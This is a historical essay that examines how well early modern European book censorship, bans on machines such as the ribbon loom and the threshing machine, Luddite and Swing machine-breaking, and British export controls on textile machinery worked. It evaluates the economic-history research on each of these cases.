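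To find out whether the indexes worked, Becker and colleagues matched 2,118 banned authors to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe by 1650. For each author, city and decade, they recorded whether anyone had printed the author's work. They then used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in printing of banned authors after an index with the change for other authors over the same years. This controls for permanent differences between authors or cities and for any trend that affects all authors equally. It assumes that printing of the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the index, as it had in the decades before most of the indexes.

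Before the index of 1544, the chance that any printer in a city within 500 kilometres of Paris published a particular banned author in a particular decade was 2.3 percent. After the index, that chance fell by 1.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to other authors. The corresponding fall after the Venetian index of 1549 was 1.4 points, from 1.9 percent. The chance changed little in Spain and Portugal, perhaps because the Spanish Inquisition had already frightened printers off.

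Indexes had a larger effect in the territory of the authority that issued them. The effect of the Paris index was 2.1 points in French cities and 1.3 points outside France. The fall outside France is clear, although Becker and colleagues conclude that indexes worked only within their own jurisdiction. However, the Paris index may not have caused that fall. Louvain issued its own list two years later, and many of the same authors were on several lists, so the method cannot cleanly separate the effects of different indexes.

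It also does not show whether printers obeyed out of fear or faith. Compliance was often stronger in areas where more places were named after saints, which hints that faith was a motive. A fall in printing in one region also does not imply a fall everywhere. After 1564, the average edition of Luther was printed about 75 kilometres further north than before.

### Venetian printers

*Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* (Comino, Galasso and Graziano, 2021) examines how censorship affected printing firms. Venice mostly ignored papal complaints until 1547, when its Protestant friends in Germany lost a war and Henry VIII of England died. Short of allies, it set up an inquisition to please the pope and the emperor. Venice drafted indexes of banned books in 1549 and 1554 but never enforced them. It did enforce the Roman Index of 1559.

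The study follows 27 family firms. Before 1547, eighteen of them had published a noticeable share of books that later appeared on an index of banned books, about 3 percent of their output on average. The other nine had published almost none. Output in the two groups followed similar trends until 1559. After that, the eighteen firms' output fell by 6.7 editions a year relative to the others, leaving it 51 percent below what it would have been if the earlier gap had held.

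About half of this gap came from growth by the less exposed firms, so it does not mean that Venetian printing halved. Comino and colleagues found this by comparing both groups with German and Swiss printers, whom the Roman Index barely touched. Each exposed firm lost about three editions a year, while each less exposed firm gained about three. There were twice as many exposed firms, so the gains replaced roughly half of the losses.

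The timing is good evidence that enforcement mattered, since the two unenforced indexes had no visible effect. But firms with many banned titles lost no more than firms with a few, which is harder to explain. Comino and colleagues suggest that punishments such as arrest or excommunication did not depend on how many banned books a printer had produced. The exposed firms may also have specialised in a kind of book that readers were abandoning anyway, during what one historian of Venice calls a genuine religious revival. The study covers firms from only one city, so it cannot rule this out.

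### Italian scholarship

Italian scholars published less and less during the centuries of censorship. The median scholar at an Italian university or academy had 93 publications, counting later editions, in 1470–1539 and 27 in 1680–1749. The median for Europe as a whole hardly changed. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, tried to estimate how much of the decline was due to the Index.

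They built a model in which each generation learns from the books of the one before. Books either conform to Catholic doctrine or do not, and printers choose between the two kinds. Censors remove a fraction β of the non-conformist books. If m is the share of authors who are non-conformist in one generation, the share in the next is

m′ = (1 − β)m² / [(1 − β)m² + (1 − m)²]

The squares mean that whichever side is ahead tends to pull further ahead, because its books are both better and easier to find. Without censorship the tipping point is 50 percent. With β at 18 percent, which is their estimate, it rises to 55 percent. They put the actual share in 1470–1539 at about 52 percent, between the two. Starting from 51.5 percent, the formula gives:

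| Period | Non-conformist share, no censorship | Non-conformist share, 18% of their books censored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1470–1539 | 52% | 52% |
| 1540–1609 | 53% | 48% |
| 1610–1679 | 56% | 41% |
| 1680–1749 | 62% | 29% |

Light censorship can therefore have a large effect over two centuries, partly because talented people move to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for example, gave up mathematics for church law, though nobody can say how far censorship explains his choice. Blasutto and de la Croix calculate that without censorship the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 percent higher by the last period, which means censorship lowered it by about 30 percent. In their 2022 working paper, the reduction was 34 percent and the non-conformist share fell to 24 percent. Because these percentage changes are in logarithms, they understate the effect on the number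 of publications. The gap of 1.82 log units corresponds to about six times as many publications for a typical scholar without censorship.

That is a very large effect to attribute to one cause, and it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The records show how many authors the Church censored, at most 11 percent in any period, but not how many were non-conformists. The model derives both the share of non-conformists and the rate of censorship from that one number. The result is also very sensitive to the starting share. If non-conformists had started at 49 percent, the same formula would predict that they died out even without censorship.

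When Blasutto and de la Croix set censorship to zero as a check, their model roughly reproduced the rise of British scholarship. But England licensed its presses until 1695, so Britain is an odd example of a country without censorship. The study is better evidence that mild censorship could have done great damage than that it actually did so.

### Did compliant cities pay for it?

Becker and colleagues also report that German-speaking cities which printed more banned books attracted more scholars and other notable people. This is a correlation, and the causation could easily run the other way, since a city full of scholars will print more controversial books. But the correlation holds for Catholic cities and not for Protestant ones, as one would expect if defying the Index was what attracted these people.

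Their result on growth is less certain. They write that cities that raised their share of banned books after 1550 had larger populations by 1600. But the paper's printed formula subtracts the later share from the earlier one, so a positive result would mean that cities that cut their share of banned books grew more. This is probably an error in the formula, but until someone clears it up, the claim that censorship slowed the growth of cities has weak support.

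### Why censorship outlasted the bans

A ruler who banned the press also lost his own use of it. Governments printed proclamations, and the Church was a major customer. Christophe Plantin of Antwerp printed more than forty editions of a single approved prayer book, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*. Censorship let the authorities suppress only the printing they feared and keep what they found useful. Francis's ban lasted six weeks, while England's cap on presses lasted about a century, with interruptions, and the Index lasted until 1966.

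European censors could not keep every banned book from every reader, but their partial control changed what people wrote and published. Protestant cities went on printing Protestant books, and in the seventeenth century Venetians began printing banned titles again. In this sense, censoring print was impossible once the presses were running, as the Catholic Herald's *The Index of Prohibited Books*, a review of Robin Vose's history of the Index, stresses. But after 1559 the Venetian firms exposed to censorship became more reluctant to publish living authors of literature, including authors who were on no index. Smuggling in banned books from Geneva could not make up for this when nobody else published what a nervous Venetian printer had turned down.

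## Did bans and machine-breaking keep looms out?

European censors mostly accepted the printing press and tried to control what was printed. In textiles, governments and workers more often tried to stop a machine from being used, usually to protect the people whose work it replaced. Some delayed a machine locally for years or decades, but none kept one out of Europe, because the work could continue in a neighboring territory. Elizabeth I's opposition to the knitting machine, a famous example, probably didn't involve a ban.

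### What the machines did

The ribbon loom wove four to six ribbons at once in the earliest account and sixteen or more later, while a weaver at an ordinary loom made one. An untrained boy could drive some versions. The stocking frame knitted a whole row of stitches in one movement and competed with hand knitters.

Two other machines threatened the jobs of the men who finished woollen cloth. These men raised the surface fibres with teasels, which are prickly plant heads, and trimmed them level with heavy shears. The gig mill raised the fibres with teasels set in a turning drum, and the shearing frame trimmed them. The power loom used water or steam power to do the work of handloom weavers.

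### The bans on the ribbon loom

The ribbon loom was in Leiden by 1604 and London by 1610, according to The Luxury Store (2022), a blog. Marcus Boxhorn, a Leiden professor, later told his students that the city's weavers had rioted against it until the magistrates banned it, apparently around 1621. If so, the city regulated the loom before banning it, since a by-law of 5 September 1617 set the widths of ribbon that weavers could make on it (Museum De Lakenhal's *Staal van rood Ordinaris hooftlint, 1617*).

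The Dutch national government also limited the loom without clearly banning it. Its ordinance of 1639 is addressed to people "using" ribbon looms and tells them what rules to follow, as its title in the Short-Title Catalogue Netherlands makes plain. Other governments went further:

| Territory | Restriction | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch Republic | Limits on use from 1623, renewed in 1639 and 1648 | The government allowed wider use in 1661 |
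| Spanish Netherlands | Ban in 1664 | The decree itself complained of ribbons smuggled from two small neighbouring lordships |
| Holy Roman Empire | Ban in 1685, renewed in 1719 | Prussia's king paid for a loom from Holland in 1718 or 1728 |
| Saxony | Ban in 1720 | The government lifted the ban in 1765 and offered bounties for new looms |

Cologne banned the loom in 1676 and then lobbied, with Augsburg, for the imperial ban. But the Holy Roman Empire was a collection of largely self-governing states, and not all of them kept the loom out. Under Frederick the Great, Prussia allowed its ribbon makers' guilds to use Swiss-style looms and said that journeymen who worked on them would keep their standing in the guild. Saxony dropped its ban in 1765, partly, it said, because other German states had already dropped theirs. It then paid fifty thalers for each new loom that could weave twelve to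 fifteen silk ribbons at once.

The Swiss looms came from Basel, where manufacturers had copied a Dutch design around 1670. They put the looms in the cottages of country weavers, which gave Basel an edge over its French competitors, according to the Historisches Museum Basel. Cologne meanwhile lost its lead in German silk to Krefeld. German History in Documents and Images' *Manufacturing Silk (1750)* dates this to the late seventeenth century. The ban did not start Cologne's decline, because the city had been losing ground since the mid-sixteenth century, long before its ban.

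Saxon weavers could not legally use the loom until 95 years after Basel had it, but the real delay was probably shorter. Saxony would hardly have needed its own ban in 1720 if the imperial ban of 1685 had kept the looms out. Merchants also opposed its renewal in 1719, which suggests that some were using the loom or wanted to. While a ban held, it protected ribbon weavers from machines in their own town, but not from cheap ribbons made elsewhere.

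Historians disagree about how typical this was. Pfister (2008), in *Craft Guilds and Technological Change*, agrees that guilds sometimes fought new machines but thinks the point is "easily overgeneralised", because people have judged guilds by broad trends rather than by the decisions of particular guilds. Ogilvie (2019), in *The European Guilds*, surveys thousands of guilds and counts blocking innovation among the harms they did. The history of the ribbon loom fits both views, since some guilds resisted it for a century, while the cottage weavers around Basel adopted it within a generation or two of its reaching Holland.

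### Did Danzig kill the inventor?

In *Capital*, Karl Marx repeated a story that the city of Danzig, now Gdańsk, had the ribbon loom's inventor secretly strangled or drowned to keep the machine from putting weavers out of work. The story comes from Secondo Lancellotti, an Italian abbé whose book appeared in Venice in 1636. Lancellotti got it from an Anton Möller of Danzig, who said he had seen the loom there about fifty years before.

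The only evidence for the killing is therefore one second-hand report, published half a century later in another country. If the killing was secret, it is also unclear how Möller knew about it. He is a better witness for the loom, which he said he saw. It is plausible that the council suppressed the loom, since other cities later did the same, but the only evidence for that is the same passage.

Marx also got the date wrong. He had Lancellotti writing in 1579, four years before Lancellotti was born. If Lancellotti wrote the passage in 1629, Möller saw the loom around 1579. Marx's date moves the loom back to about 1529, and The Luxury Store still dates it to around 1530.

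### Did Elizabeth I refuse William Lee a patent?

Suleyman's example of the knitting machine comes from the life of William Lee, who is supposed to have invented the stocking frame in 1589 and shown it to Elizabeth I. Gravener Henson, a leader of the Nottingham framework knitters, told the full story in a history published in 1831. In the passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *The Story of William Lee and His Knitting Machine* (2019), the queen goes to see the frame incognito, is disappointed that it makes woollen stockings and not silk ones, and refuses Lee money and a patent. In the usual telling, she fears for the livelihoods of her poor subjects who knit.

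Henson was writing more than two centuries later, and there is no contemporary evidence of a refusal. Costume Historian's *Framework Knitting in England to 1700* (2024) traces even the 1589 date, and the claim that Lee was a vicar, to a 1677 book. The first real record of Lee is a partnership agreement of 6 June 1600 with George Brooke, a nobleman's son. Lee lost his backer in 1603, when the Crown executed Brooke for his part in a plot. In 1609 the London Weavers' Company admitted Lee on condition that he pay it £1 for every machine he set up. By 1612 he was in Rouen, starting a stocking business with a French partner.

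Even if Elizabeth did refuse Lee a patent, that would not have banned his invention. A patent would have given him the sole right to use it, so refusing one would have left everyone free to build frames.

The frame did spread slowly at first, but there are other explanations. Lee's original machine reportedly made only 8 stitches to the inch, while surviving stockings of the period have between 15 and 25. A former apprentice is said to have raised the count to 20. England had about 700 frames in 1669, 8,000 or 9,000 in 1714 and about 14,000 by 1750. Suleyman's first example of failed containment is therefore better described as an invention that needed more work and then spread widely.

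### The French ban on printed cottons

In 1686, to protect its silk and wool producers, France banned the import of printed cottons from India and the printing of cotton within the country. The ban lasted until 1759, and officials enforced it with fines, confiscation and, for smugglers, the galleys or even death. Later orders also forbade people to wear printed cotton.

Despite the ban, smugglers brought Indian cloth and European copies into France, and fashionable women wore them openly. Cloth printing moved just across the border, to Geneva, Neuchâtel, Zurich and Mulhouse, which was then an independent city allied with the Swiss. Some of the printers were French Protestants who had fled after losing their religious freedom in 1685. When France lifted the ban, it had to bring some of the skill back from abroad. Christophe-Philippe Oberkampf, who opened what became France's most famous printworks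 at Jouy in 1760, was a German who had worked in Mulhouse.

In Britain, by contrast, an act of 1700 stopped people from wearing printed cottons from Asia but let merchants import them for re-export, and ships bound for the colonies doubled back and landed them at other British ports. The act also allowed imports of plain white cotton, which British printers could legally print and sell at home. The number of printworks grew, according to the history blog Rizensun (2015), and by 1702 the wool and silk weavers were complaining again. In 1721 Parliament responded by banning the wearing of most printed cottons, but printers could still print linen and work for export.

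The French ban probably delayed legal cotton printing in France by most of its 73 years, since demand was strong throughout and a major printworks opened the year after the ban ended. Consumers paid higher prices, smugglers were harshly punished, and French printers lost their trade to foreigners. The silk and wool producers gained less than they had hoped because smuggled cloth kept entering the country.

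### Gig mills in the West of England

English cloth finishers claimed that the law was on their side, because an act of 1552 had banned gig mills and had never been repealed. Employers argued that the act meant a different machine. Gloucestershire clothiers had used gig mills for generations, but shearmen had kept them out of most of Wiltshire. When clothiers there brought them in, workers burned mills and hayricks in the summer of 1802. Thomas Helliker, a young shearman, was hanged in 1803.

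The workers also hired lawyers and petitioned Parliament to enforce the old law. Parliament instead suspended it every year from 1803 and repealed it in 1809. The ban was law for more than 250 years, but it was effective only where organised workers could enforce it. The shearmen of Leeds did so as well, while gig mills ran a few miles away around Huddersfield and Halifax. Where workers enforced the ban, the delay lasted decades, long enough for many shearmen to finish their working lives in the trade.

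### The Luddites

By 1811 the knitters of the Midlands earned their living on the stocking frame, the machine Elizabeth had supposedly protected earlier knitters from. That year some of them began to smash frames in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. The movement spread to Yorkshire, where finishers attacked shearing frames, and to Lancashire, where crowds attacked mills with power looms. Attacks recurred until 1816.

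Parker Intel's *The First Machine Age (1769–1945)*, which credits the historians E. P. Thompson and Eric Hobsbawm, reports that the Luddites broke more than 1,000 knitting frames and power looms, and that the government responded with 14,000 troops and 17 executions. Hobsbawm himself gave a figure of 12,000 troops, still more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. The execution figure is too low, since seventeen men were hanged at York alone in January 1813, and others at Lancaster and Chester. Britain had nearly 30,000 stocking frames at the time, so even if every broken machine had been one of these, the Luddites would have destroyed only about one in thirty.

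In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, despite Lord Byron's objections in the House of Lords. But most of the hangings were for crimes that already carried the death penalty. The men hanged at York were convicted of murdering a mill owner, attacking a mill, or stealing weapons and money.

Luddism did not delay the machines by much. Individual owners held off for a while, but the total numbers kept growing through the years of the attacks. Thompson quotes figures for Yorkshire in which gig mills increased from 5 to 72 between 1806 and 1817, and machine-driven shears from about 100 to 1,462. By then 1,170 of the county's 3,378 shearmen were out of work. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 14,000 in 1820.

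### Did the Luddites want to abolish machines?

Many historians think the Luddites objected to how employers used machines, not to the machines themselves. The Midland knitters are good evidence for this, since they worked on frames themselves. They tended to break the frames of hosiers who cut pay, hired workers without an apprenticeship, or made cheap stockings by cutting up wide pieces of knitted cloth. They often spared frames in the same village whose owners kept to the old terms. Kevin Binfield, who edited a collection of Luddite writings, told Korn Ferry's *The Original Luddites* that machines were producing "shoddier articles, more cheaply, and displacing workers". The article adds that the Luddites worried less about new machines than about being replaced by less skilled people.

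They also tried to win their terms through legislation. In 1812 Henson and the knitters' committee promoted a bill against bad work and unfair payment, which the Commons passed and the Lords rejected. According to Thompson, some Yorkshire shearmen had proposed bringing in machines gradually, or taxing machine-finished cloth to support men who lost their work.

Ownership also affected which machines people attacked. In 1779, Lancashire rioters wrecked large spinning machines but spared spinning jennies of up to 24 spindles, which a family could work at home. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) open a paper on machines and wages with an old complaint that "the Jennyes are in the Hands of the Poor", while the patent machines were generally in the hands of the rich.

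The claim that the Luddites wanted better terms is fair for the Midland knitters but misleading for the Luddites as a whole. It fits the shearmen much less well. A shearing frame was worth buying mainly because it let an employer manage with fewer skilled men. A rule that he must keep those men on at the old rate would have removed most of its value, so in practice it might have worked as a ban. The Yorkshire attacks on shearing frames and the Lancashire attacks on power looms look like attempts to get rid of the machines, whatever compromises the workers might have accepted earlier.

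### Machine-breaking in revolutionary France

French workers faced a much weaker state, which mounted nothing like the British deployment of troops to protect machine owners. From July 1789, as royal authority collapsed, crowds in and around Rouen broke into workshops and destroyed spinning machines, many built to English designs. Metalworkers in Saint-Étienne wrecked new machinery the same year.

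In *The Path Not Taken* (2006), the historian Jeff Horn argues that this fear of workers lasted, making French manufacturers and officials wary of provoking another uprising, and that France therefore industrialised more slowly and with more help from the state. If he is right, French machine-breakers achieved far more than the Luddites, because they frightened people who had not yet bought machines.

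But the effect of the riots is hard to isolate, because France was also going through revolution, inflation and more than twenty years of war. In a simpler explanation, the economic historian Robert Allen argues that the jenny spread slowly because French labour was so cheap that the machine barely paid for itself. Horn's account is plausible for places such as Rouen, where owners had seen the destruction, but much weaker for the whole country.

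### The Swing riots

The most successful English machine-breakers were farm workers. The threshing machine, invented in 1786, separates grain from its husks. Farm workers had done this by hand with flails and earned up to half of their winter income from it. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy the machines, and the unrest spread under the name of another invented leader, Captain Swing. There were more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. Courts sent hundreds of people to Australia and passed 252 death sentences, of which only 19 were carried out.

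In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested how much threshing machines contributed to the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning the machines, added machines listed in farming surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in those with at least one.

This comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, or something else may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, meaning something that affects how many machines a parish had but should not otherwise affect riots. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes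 with none, and far fewer riots. Before 1830, heavy-soil parishes had no less unrest than others, which makes it more likely that the machines explain the difference.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The simple comparison, with controls, gives about 0.4 extra riots for each recorded machine, while the soil method gives more than 6. At the larger figure, the recorded machines would account for 0.39 riots per parish, more than the 0.31 that actually occurred. One problem is that the newspapers missed most machines, since only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine had an advertisement for one. Another is that wheat farming may have affected labourers in other ways, for example by making more of them depend on seasonal wages.

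Machines also mattered more where labourers had fewer alternatives. The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, and it was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers had kept animals. A bad harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the outbreak to a wildfire.

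The riots seem to have kept threshing machines away for years. Some magistrates had urged farmers to give them up, and some farmers dismantled their own. Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), judged that the machines did not return on the old scale and called the riots the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. The abstract of *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier version of Caprettini and Voth's work, reports that adoption and patenting slowed "for decades" in the affected areas. That result does not appear in the main text published in 2020, so it deserves less confidence than the findings about what caused the riots. Steam threshing was common by the 1850s, which suggests a delay of perhaps ten to twenty years in the worst-hit counties, a large part of a labourer's working life.

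### Who bore the cost of the machines

Educated commentators mostly told workers that they would gain in the end. Thomas Paine called every labour-saving machine a blessing, and the economist David Ricardo at first agreed that displaced workers would find new jobs at better pay. But in the third edition of his *Principles*, Ricardo added a chapter conceding that machines could harm labourers, according to the World Economic Forum's *Death to machines?* (2014).

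Hand-spinners, mostly women working at home, are the clearest example. Riots in Lancashire in 1768 and 1779 failed to save their trade. From about 1770, new machines replaced textile work that had employed 8 percent of the British population, according to Past & Present's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*. Job losses reached the hundreds of thousands by the early nineteenth century, and many rural areas lost their industry altogether, according to The British Academy's *Stranded spinsters*. The new spinning jobs were in factory districts, often far from the villages where hand-spinners had worked.

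In a blog post for LSE, Caprettini and Voth suggest that governments should respond to such losses with welfare and alternative employment "instead of constraining the pace of technology adoption". Their finding about manufacturing towns supports the idea that other jobs reduce violence. But they measured where people rioted, not how displaced labourers fared, so the finding cannot show whether introducing the machines more slowly would have been better for those labourers.

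## Could states keep new machines from their rivals?

The guilds and workers who fought new machines wanted to keep them out of their own towns, but governments whose manufacturers already had a profitable machine worried that foreigners would copy it. These governments used export controls to try to keep the machine, its plans and the workers who understood it in the country. Britain did this for well over a century, but its main spinning machines still reached the Continent within about four to twenty years. These controls probably account for only a small part of that delay.

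### The Italian silk mills

Silk throwing means twisting raw silk into thread strong enough to weave. Bologna had water-powered machines for it by the fourteenth century and threatened to execute anyone who took the secret abroad. The machines spread to Piedmont in the 1660s anyway. They reached England around 1720, when Thomas and John Lombe set up a mill at Derby.

The famous story of how the Italian machine designs reached Derby comes from William Hutton's *An account of John Lombe's silk-mill at Derby, 1791*. In it, John Lombe bribes his way into an Italian mill, secretly draws the machinery and escapes by ship with two Italian workmen. A woman then follows him from Italy and apparently poisons him. Hutton worked in the Derby mill as a boy, but he started in 1730, eight years after John died, and published the story six decades later. Modern accounts disagree about the details. Swan (2016),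 in *The History of Derby Silk Mill*, writes that John left in 1717 and bribed a priest, while Revolutionary Players' *Thomas Lombe* dates his voyage to 1714.

Thomas Lombe received a patent in 1718, and in 1732 the government paid him about £14,000 on condition that he deposit models of his machines, according to the Science Museum Group's *Coloured drawing depicting Lombe's silk throwing machine*. John Lombe died in 1722, but there is no good evidence that anyone poisoned him.

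The design was not much of a secret either. History of Information's *Lombe's Silk Throwing Mill* mentions a drawing of a hand-powered throwing machine from 1487. In 1607 Vittorio Zonca published detailed engravings of a water-powered one, and the Bodleian Library in Oxford had a copy of his book by 1620. English investors knew about the Italian machinery by 1692, when a group petitioned for permission to form a company to bring it in, according to Grace's Guide. Thomas Cotchett then built a silk mill at Derby with Dutch machines, and it failed. Lombe, who had worked for Cotchett, came back from Italy with workmen as well as drawings, according to Derwent Valley Mills' *Key Sites*. The workmen may explain why he succeeded, but so could better machines and more money.

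If English demand for the machine began around 1692, the wait was less than thirty years, and Cotchett's poor equipment caused part of it.

### What Britain forbade

Britain's own controls began in 1696, when Parliament banned the export of William Lee's stocking frame. The next law, passed in 1719, set fines and prison terms for anyone who enticed an artisan abroad. Parliament was responding to the financier John Law, who had been recruiting British watchmakers and metalworkers for France. An artisan who ignored an official warning to come home could lose his property and his rights as a British subject.

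Later acts raised the penalties and covered more trades. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists the statutes. Parliament protected wool and silk tools in 1750, cotton and linen tools in 1774, and equipment for metalworking, paper, glass, pottery and leather in 1785 and 1786. From 1781 the textile laws also covered models and plans.

Enforcement was weak, especially against emigrating artisans. Customs officers could ask an emigrant to swear that he was not an artisan, but they had little way to check. Jeremy found an 1817 letter in which Samuel Mearbeck, who had left England with his cutlery tools, described his arrival in Boston. American customs officers asked him whether he had sworn a false oath to get away. He quoted a line of satirical verse saying that an oath belongs to the man who imposes it, and the officers laughed and wrote the line down.

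Britain also had few officials abroad who could identify offenders. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short commentary on Jeremy's research, mentions one exception, an energetic consul in Philadelphia who once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants could not intercept them.

### How the knowledge left

France recruited British workers throughout the eighteenth century despite the 1719 act, as John Harris shows in *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*. One of its best recruiters was John Holker, a Manchester man who had backed the failed Jacobite rebellion. He worked for the French government for decades, obtaining samples and tools and persuading English workmen to follow him (ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*).

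The best-known emigrant to America is Samuel Slater, who had trained in Derbyshire under a partner of Richard Arkwright. Arkwright had patented the water frame, a water-powered spinning machine, in 1769. Slater left for the United States in 1789, aged 21, without any drawings. Moses Brown, the Rhode Island merchant who hired him, already owned machines built on Arkwright's pattern, but they did not work properly and nobody there knew how to fix them. Slater had years of practice at running such machines, although popular accounts stress that he had memorised the designs. By the end of 1790 he had a small mill spinning yarn. *The Industrial Revolution in the United States* (Rosenbloom, 2025) reports that its workforce was ten children and one adult supervisor.

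Rosenbloom also describes an attempt to get the water frame without the workers who used it. In 1787 Tench Coxe of Philadelphia arranged for someone to bring the plans out of Britain. Customs officials stopped the shipment, but he got models by another route within a year. Even with the models, the United States had no successful mill until Slater's.

In 1799 a textile firm at Verviers, in what is now Belgium, hired the Lancashire mechanic William Cockerill to build spinning machines. He stayed, and his family became leading machine-makers. Around the same time, Lieven Bauwens of Ghent smuggled spinning mules out of England in pieces and hired English workmen to assemble and run them. The mule combined the water frame's rollers with the spinning jenny's many spindles and made finer, stronger yarn than the jenny.

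Francis Cabot Lowell fits the pattern less well, because he was a Boston merchant who had never worked in a mill. He visited British factories between 1810 and 1812. Some accounts say he memorised the design of the power loom, and others say he smuggled out plans. Either way, he needed a skilled American mechanic, Paul Moody, to build one that worked. Early power looms broke weak thread and were hard to adjust, so Lowell made a single coarse cloth that suited them. His company began production at Waltham, Massachusetts, in January 1815. By then New England had enough skilled mechanics to build machines from what a visitor had learned abroad.

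Enough skilled British textile workers emigrated to America for Jeremy's *Transatlantic Industrial Revolution* (1981) to tabulate them by trade. Its tables draw partly on the lists of enemy aliens that the United States compiled during the War of 1812.

### Licences and smuggling

In 1824, Parliament gave up trying to stop artisans from leaving the country. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a Commons committee had concluded that stopping a determined artisan was "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The committee also heard that many British artisans stayed abroad because they wrongly believed they had broken the law by leaving, which meant the law was helping to keep their skills in foreign workshops.

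The ban on exporting machines lasted until 1843 because many manufacturers wanted it. In 1825, petitioners from Nottingham described the "immense advantages" of having the machinery to themselves (Hansard). The government compromised by letting the Board of Trade license exports that seemed harmless. William Huskisson, its president, said in 1826 that he would allow bulky machines that contained a lot of raw material and try to hold back modern ones whose value lay in their ingenuity. The MP Emerson Tennent had heard that officials approved any machine driven by a screw an inch and a half thick.

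According to Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery* (1841), steam engines and most tools could be exported without a licence, machines for preparing fibre needed one, and finishing machines could not be exported. But "tools" included huge lathes and planing machines, which foreigners could use to make the forbidden machines. Tennent compared this to giving away the tree and refusing to send the fruit. He had also visited a new machine works in Hamburg with an English director, workmen and tools, and even English coal.

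Smuggling had become a regular trade with known prices. The machine-makers reported that it added 10 to 25 percent to the cost of small machines, 40 to 50 percent to the cost of bulky ones, and an average of 25 percent to the cost of a whole cotton mill. Exporters could buy insurance against seizure. One man shipped 500 banned cutters for finishing woollen cloth by declaring them as chaff cutters, a farm tool.

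William Gladstone, the future prime minister, told the Commons in 1843 that customs officers could do little to stop machines being smuggled out (Hansard). Officers could seize smuggled brandy after it had entered Britain, but they couldn't seize a machine once it had left. Smugglers sent machines out in parts, so officers usually caught only some of them. The seized parts were worthless to anyone else, so the owner could buy them back for almost nothing and export them again. A witness boasted that he could export Edinburgh Castle this way, according to a Lords debate of the same year (Hansard).

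Charles Hindley, an MP who opposed repeal, replied that the government had not really tried. He suggested making manufacturers declare every machine they built, since their workmen and neighbours always knew when one was for export. This might have worked better than searching ships, but it would have needed many more officials, and nobody tried it.

Nobody knows how much machinery was smuggled. Legal exports rose from £60,028 in 1831 to £387,096 in 1840. In 1843 another MP put them at £500,000 for the past year and assumed smugglers had taken out twice as much. He gave no evidence, however, and he wanted the ban repealed. Jeremy, who worked through the Board of Trade's records, concludes that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time.

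### Did the laws cause the delay?

Rosenbloom gives dates, taken from unpublished notes by the economic historian Gregory Clark, for when five British machines were first used on the Continent. Comparing them with the statutes gives a rough test of whether export bans slowed machines down:

| Machine | Britain | Continent | Lag in years | Export ban during the lag? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
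| Newcomen steam engine | 1712 | 1721 | 9 | No |
| Spinning jenny | 1768 | 1772 | 4 | No, the cotton ban came in 1774 |
| Water frame | 1769 | 1779 | 10 | Yes, from 1774 |
| Watt steam engine | about 1775 | 1778 | 3 | No |
| Spinning mule | 1779 | 1799 | 20 | Yes |

Five machines are too few to separate the effect of export bans from other causes of delay. The two banned machines had the longest lags, as one would expect if the bans worked, but they were also harder to copy than the jenny, which a competent carpenter could build. The mule's lag includes the French Revolution and several years of war, which disrupted trade and investment regardless of British law. The Newcomen engine was under no export ban, yet its lag was nine years, almost as long as the water frame's.

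The machines reached the United States in a similar order. Philadelphia had two jennies within five years of the patent, one built by a local craftsman, while the water frame took 21 years to arrive. The power loom's delay is harder to measure. Edmund Cartwright patented one in 1785, thirty years before Lowell's mill opened, but power looms were still rare in Britain in 1813. Inventors spent most of those thirty years making the machine practical, so Lowell was not far behind Britain.

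Some technologies spread slowly even when foreigners knew about them. American ironmakers knew the advantages of British coal-based methods but kept using charcoal into the 1830s because they lacked suitable coal. Pennsylvania had plenty of anthracite, a hard coal that did not work in the usual furnaces. The problem was solved in the early 1840s, after a local company brought over a Welsh ironmaster, David Thomas, who knew a new method. Emigration from Britain had been legal since 1824, so the law cannot explain that delay.

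Getting a machine did not ensure that a country could compete. Ten years after Slater's mill opened, the United States had about 2,000 cotton spindles, while Britain had 3.3 million. British cloth was cheaper even after being shipped across the Atlantic. American mills multiplied only after December 1807, when Congress banned trade with Britain.

The importance of skill is clearest after 1843, when anyone could buy the machines. *Technology in the Great Divergence* (Clark and Feenstra, 2003) describes how British firms then sold foreigners a package that included managers and skilled operatives to train local workers. Buyers would hardly have needed those people if the machine or its drawings had been enough. Even a supporter of the export ban had told the Commons in 1826 that the machines already abroad were imperfect and needed British workmen to repair them (Hansard).

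By the end, the ban's main effect was to raise foreign manufacturers' costs slightly. Gladstone cited an estimate, from opponents of repeal, that machinery made up at most 5 percent of the value of the finished goods. If so, a smuggling premium of 25 percent would have raised the cost of the goods by at most 1.25 percent. This calculation leaves out delays and inferior machines, and some buyers paid a higher premium. Even so, the ban seems unlikely to have decided which manufacturers won a market.

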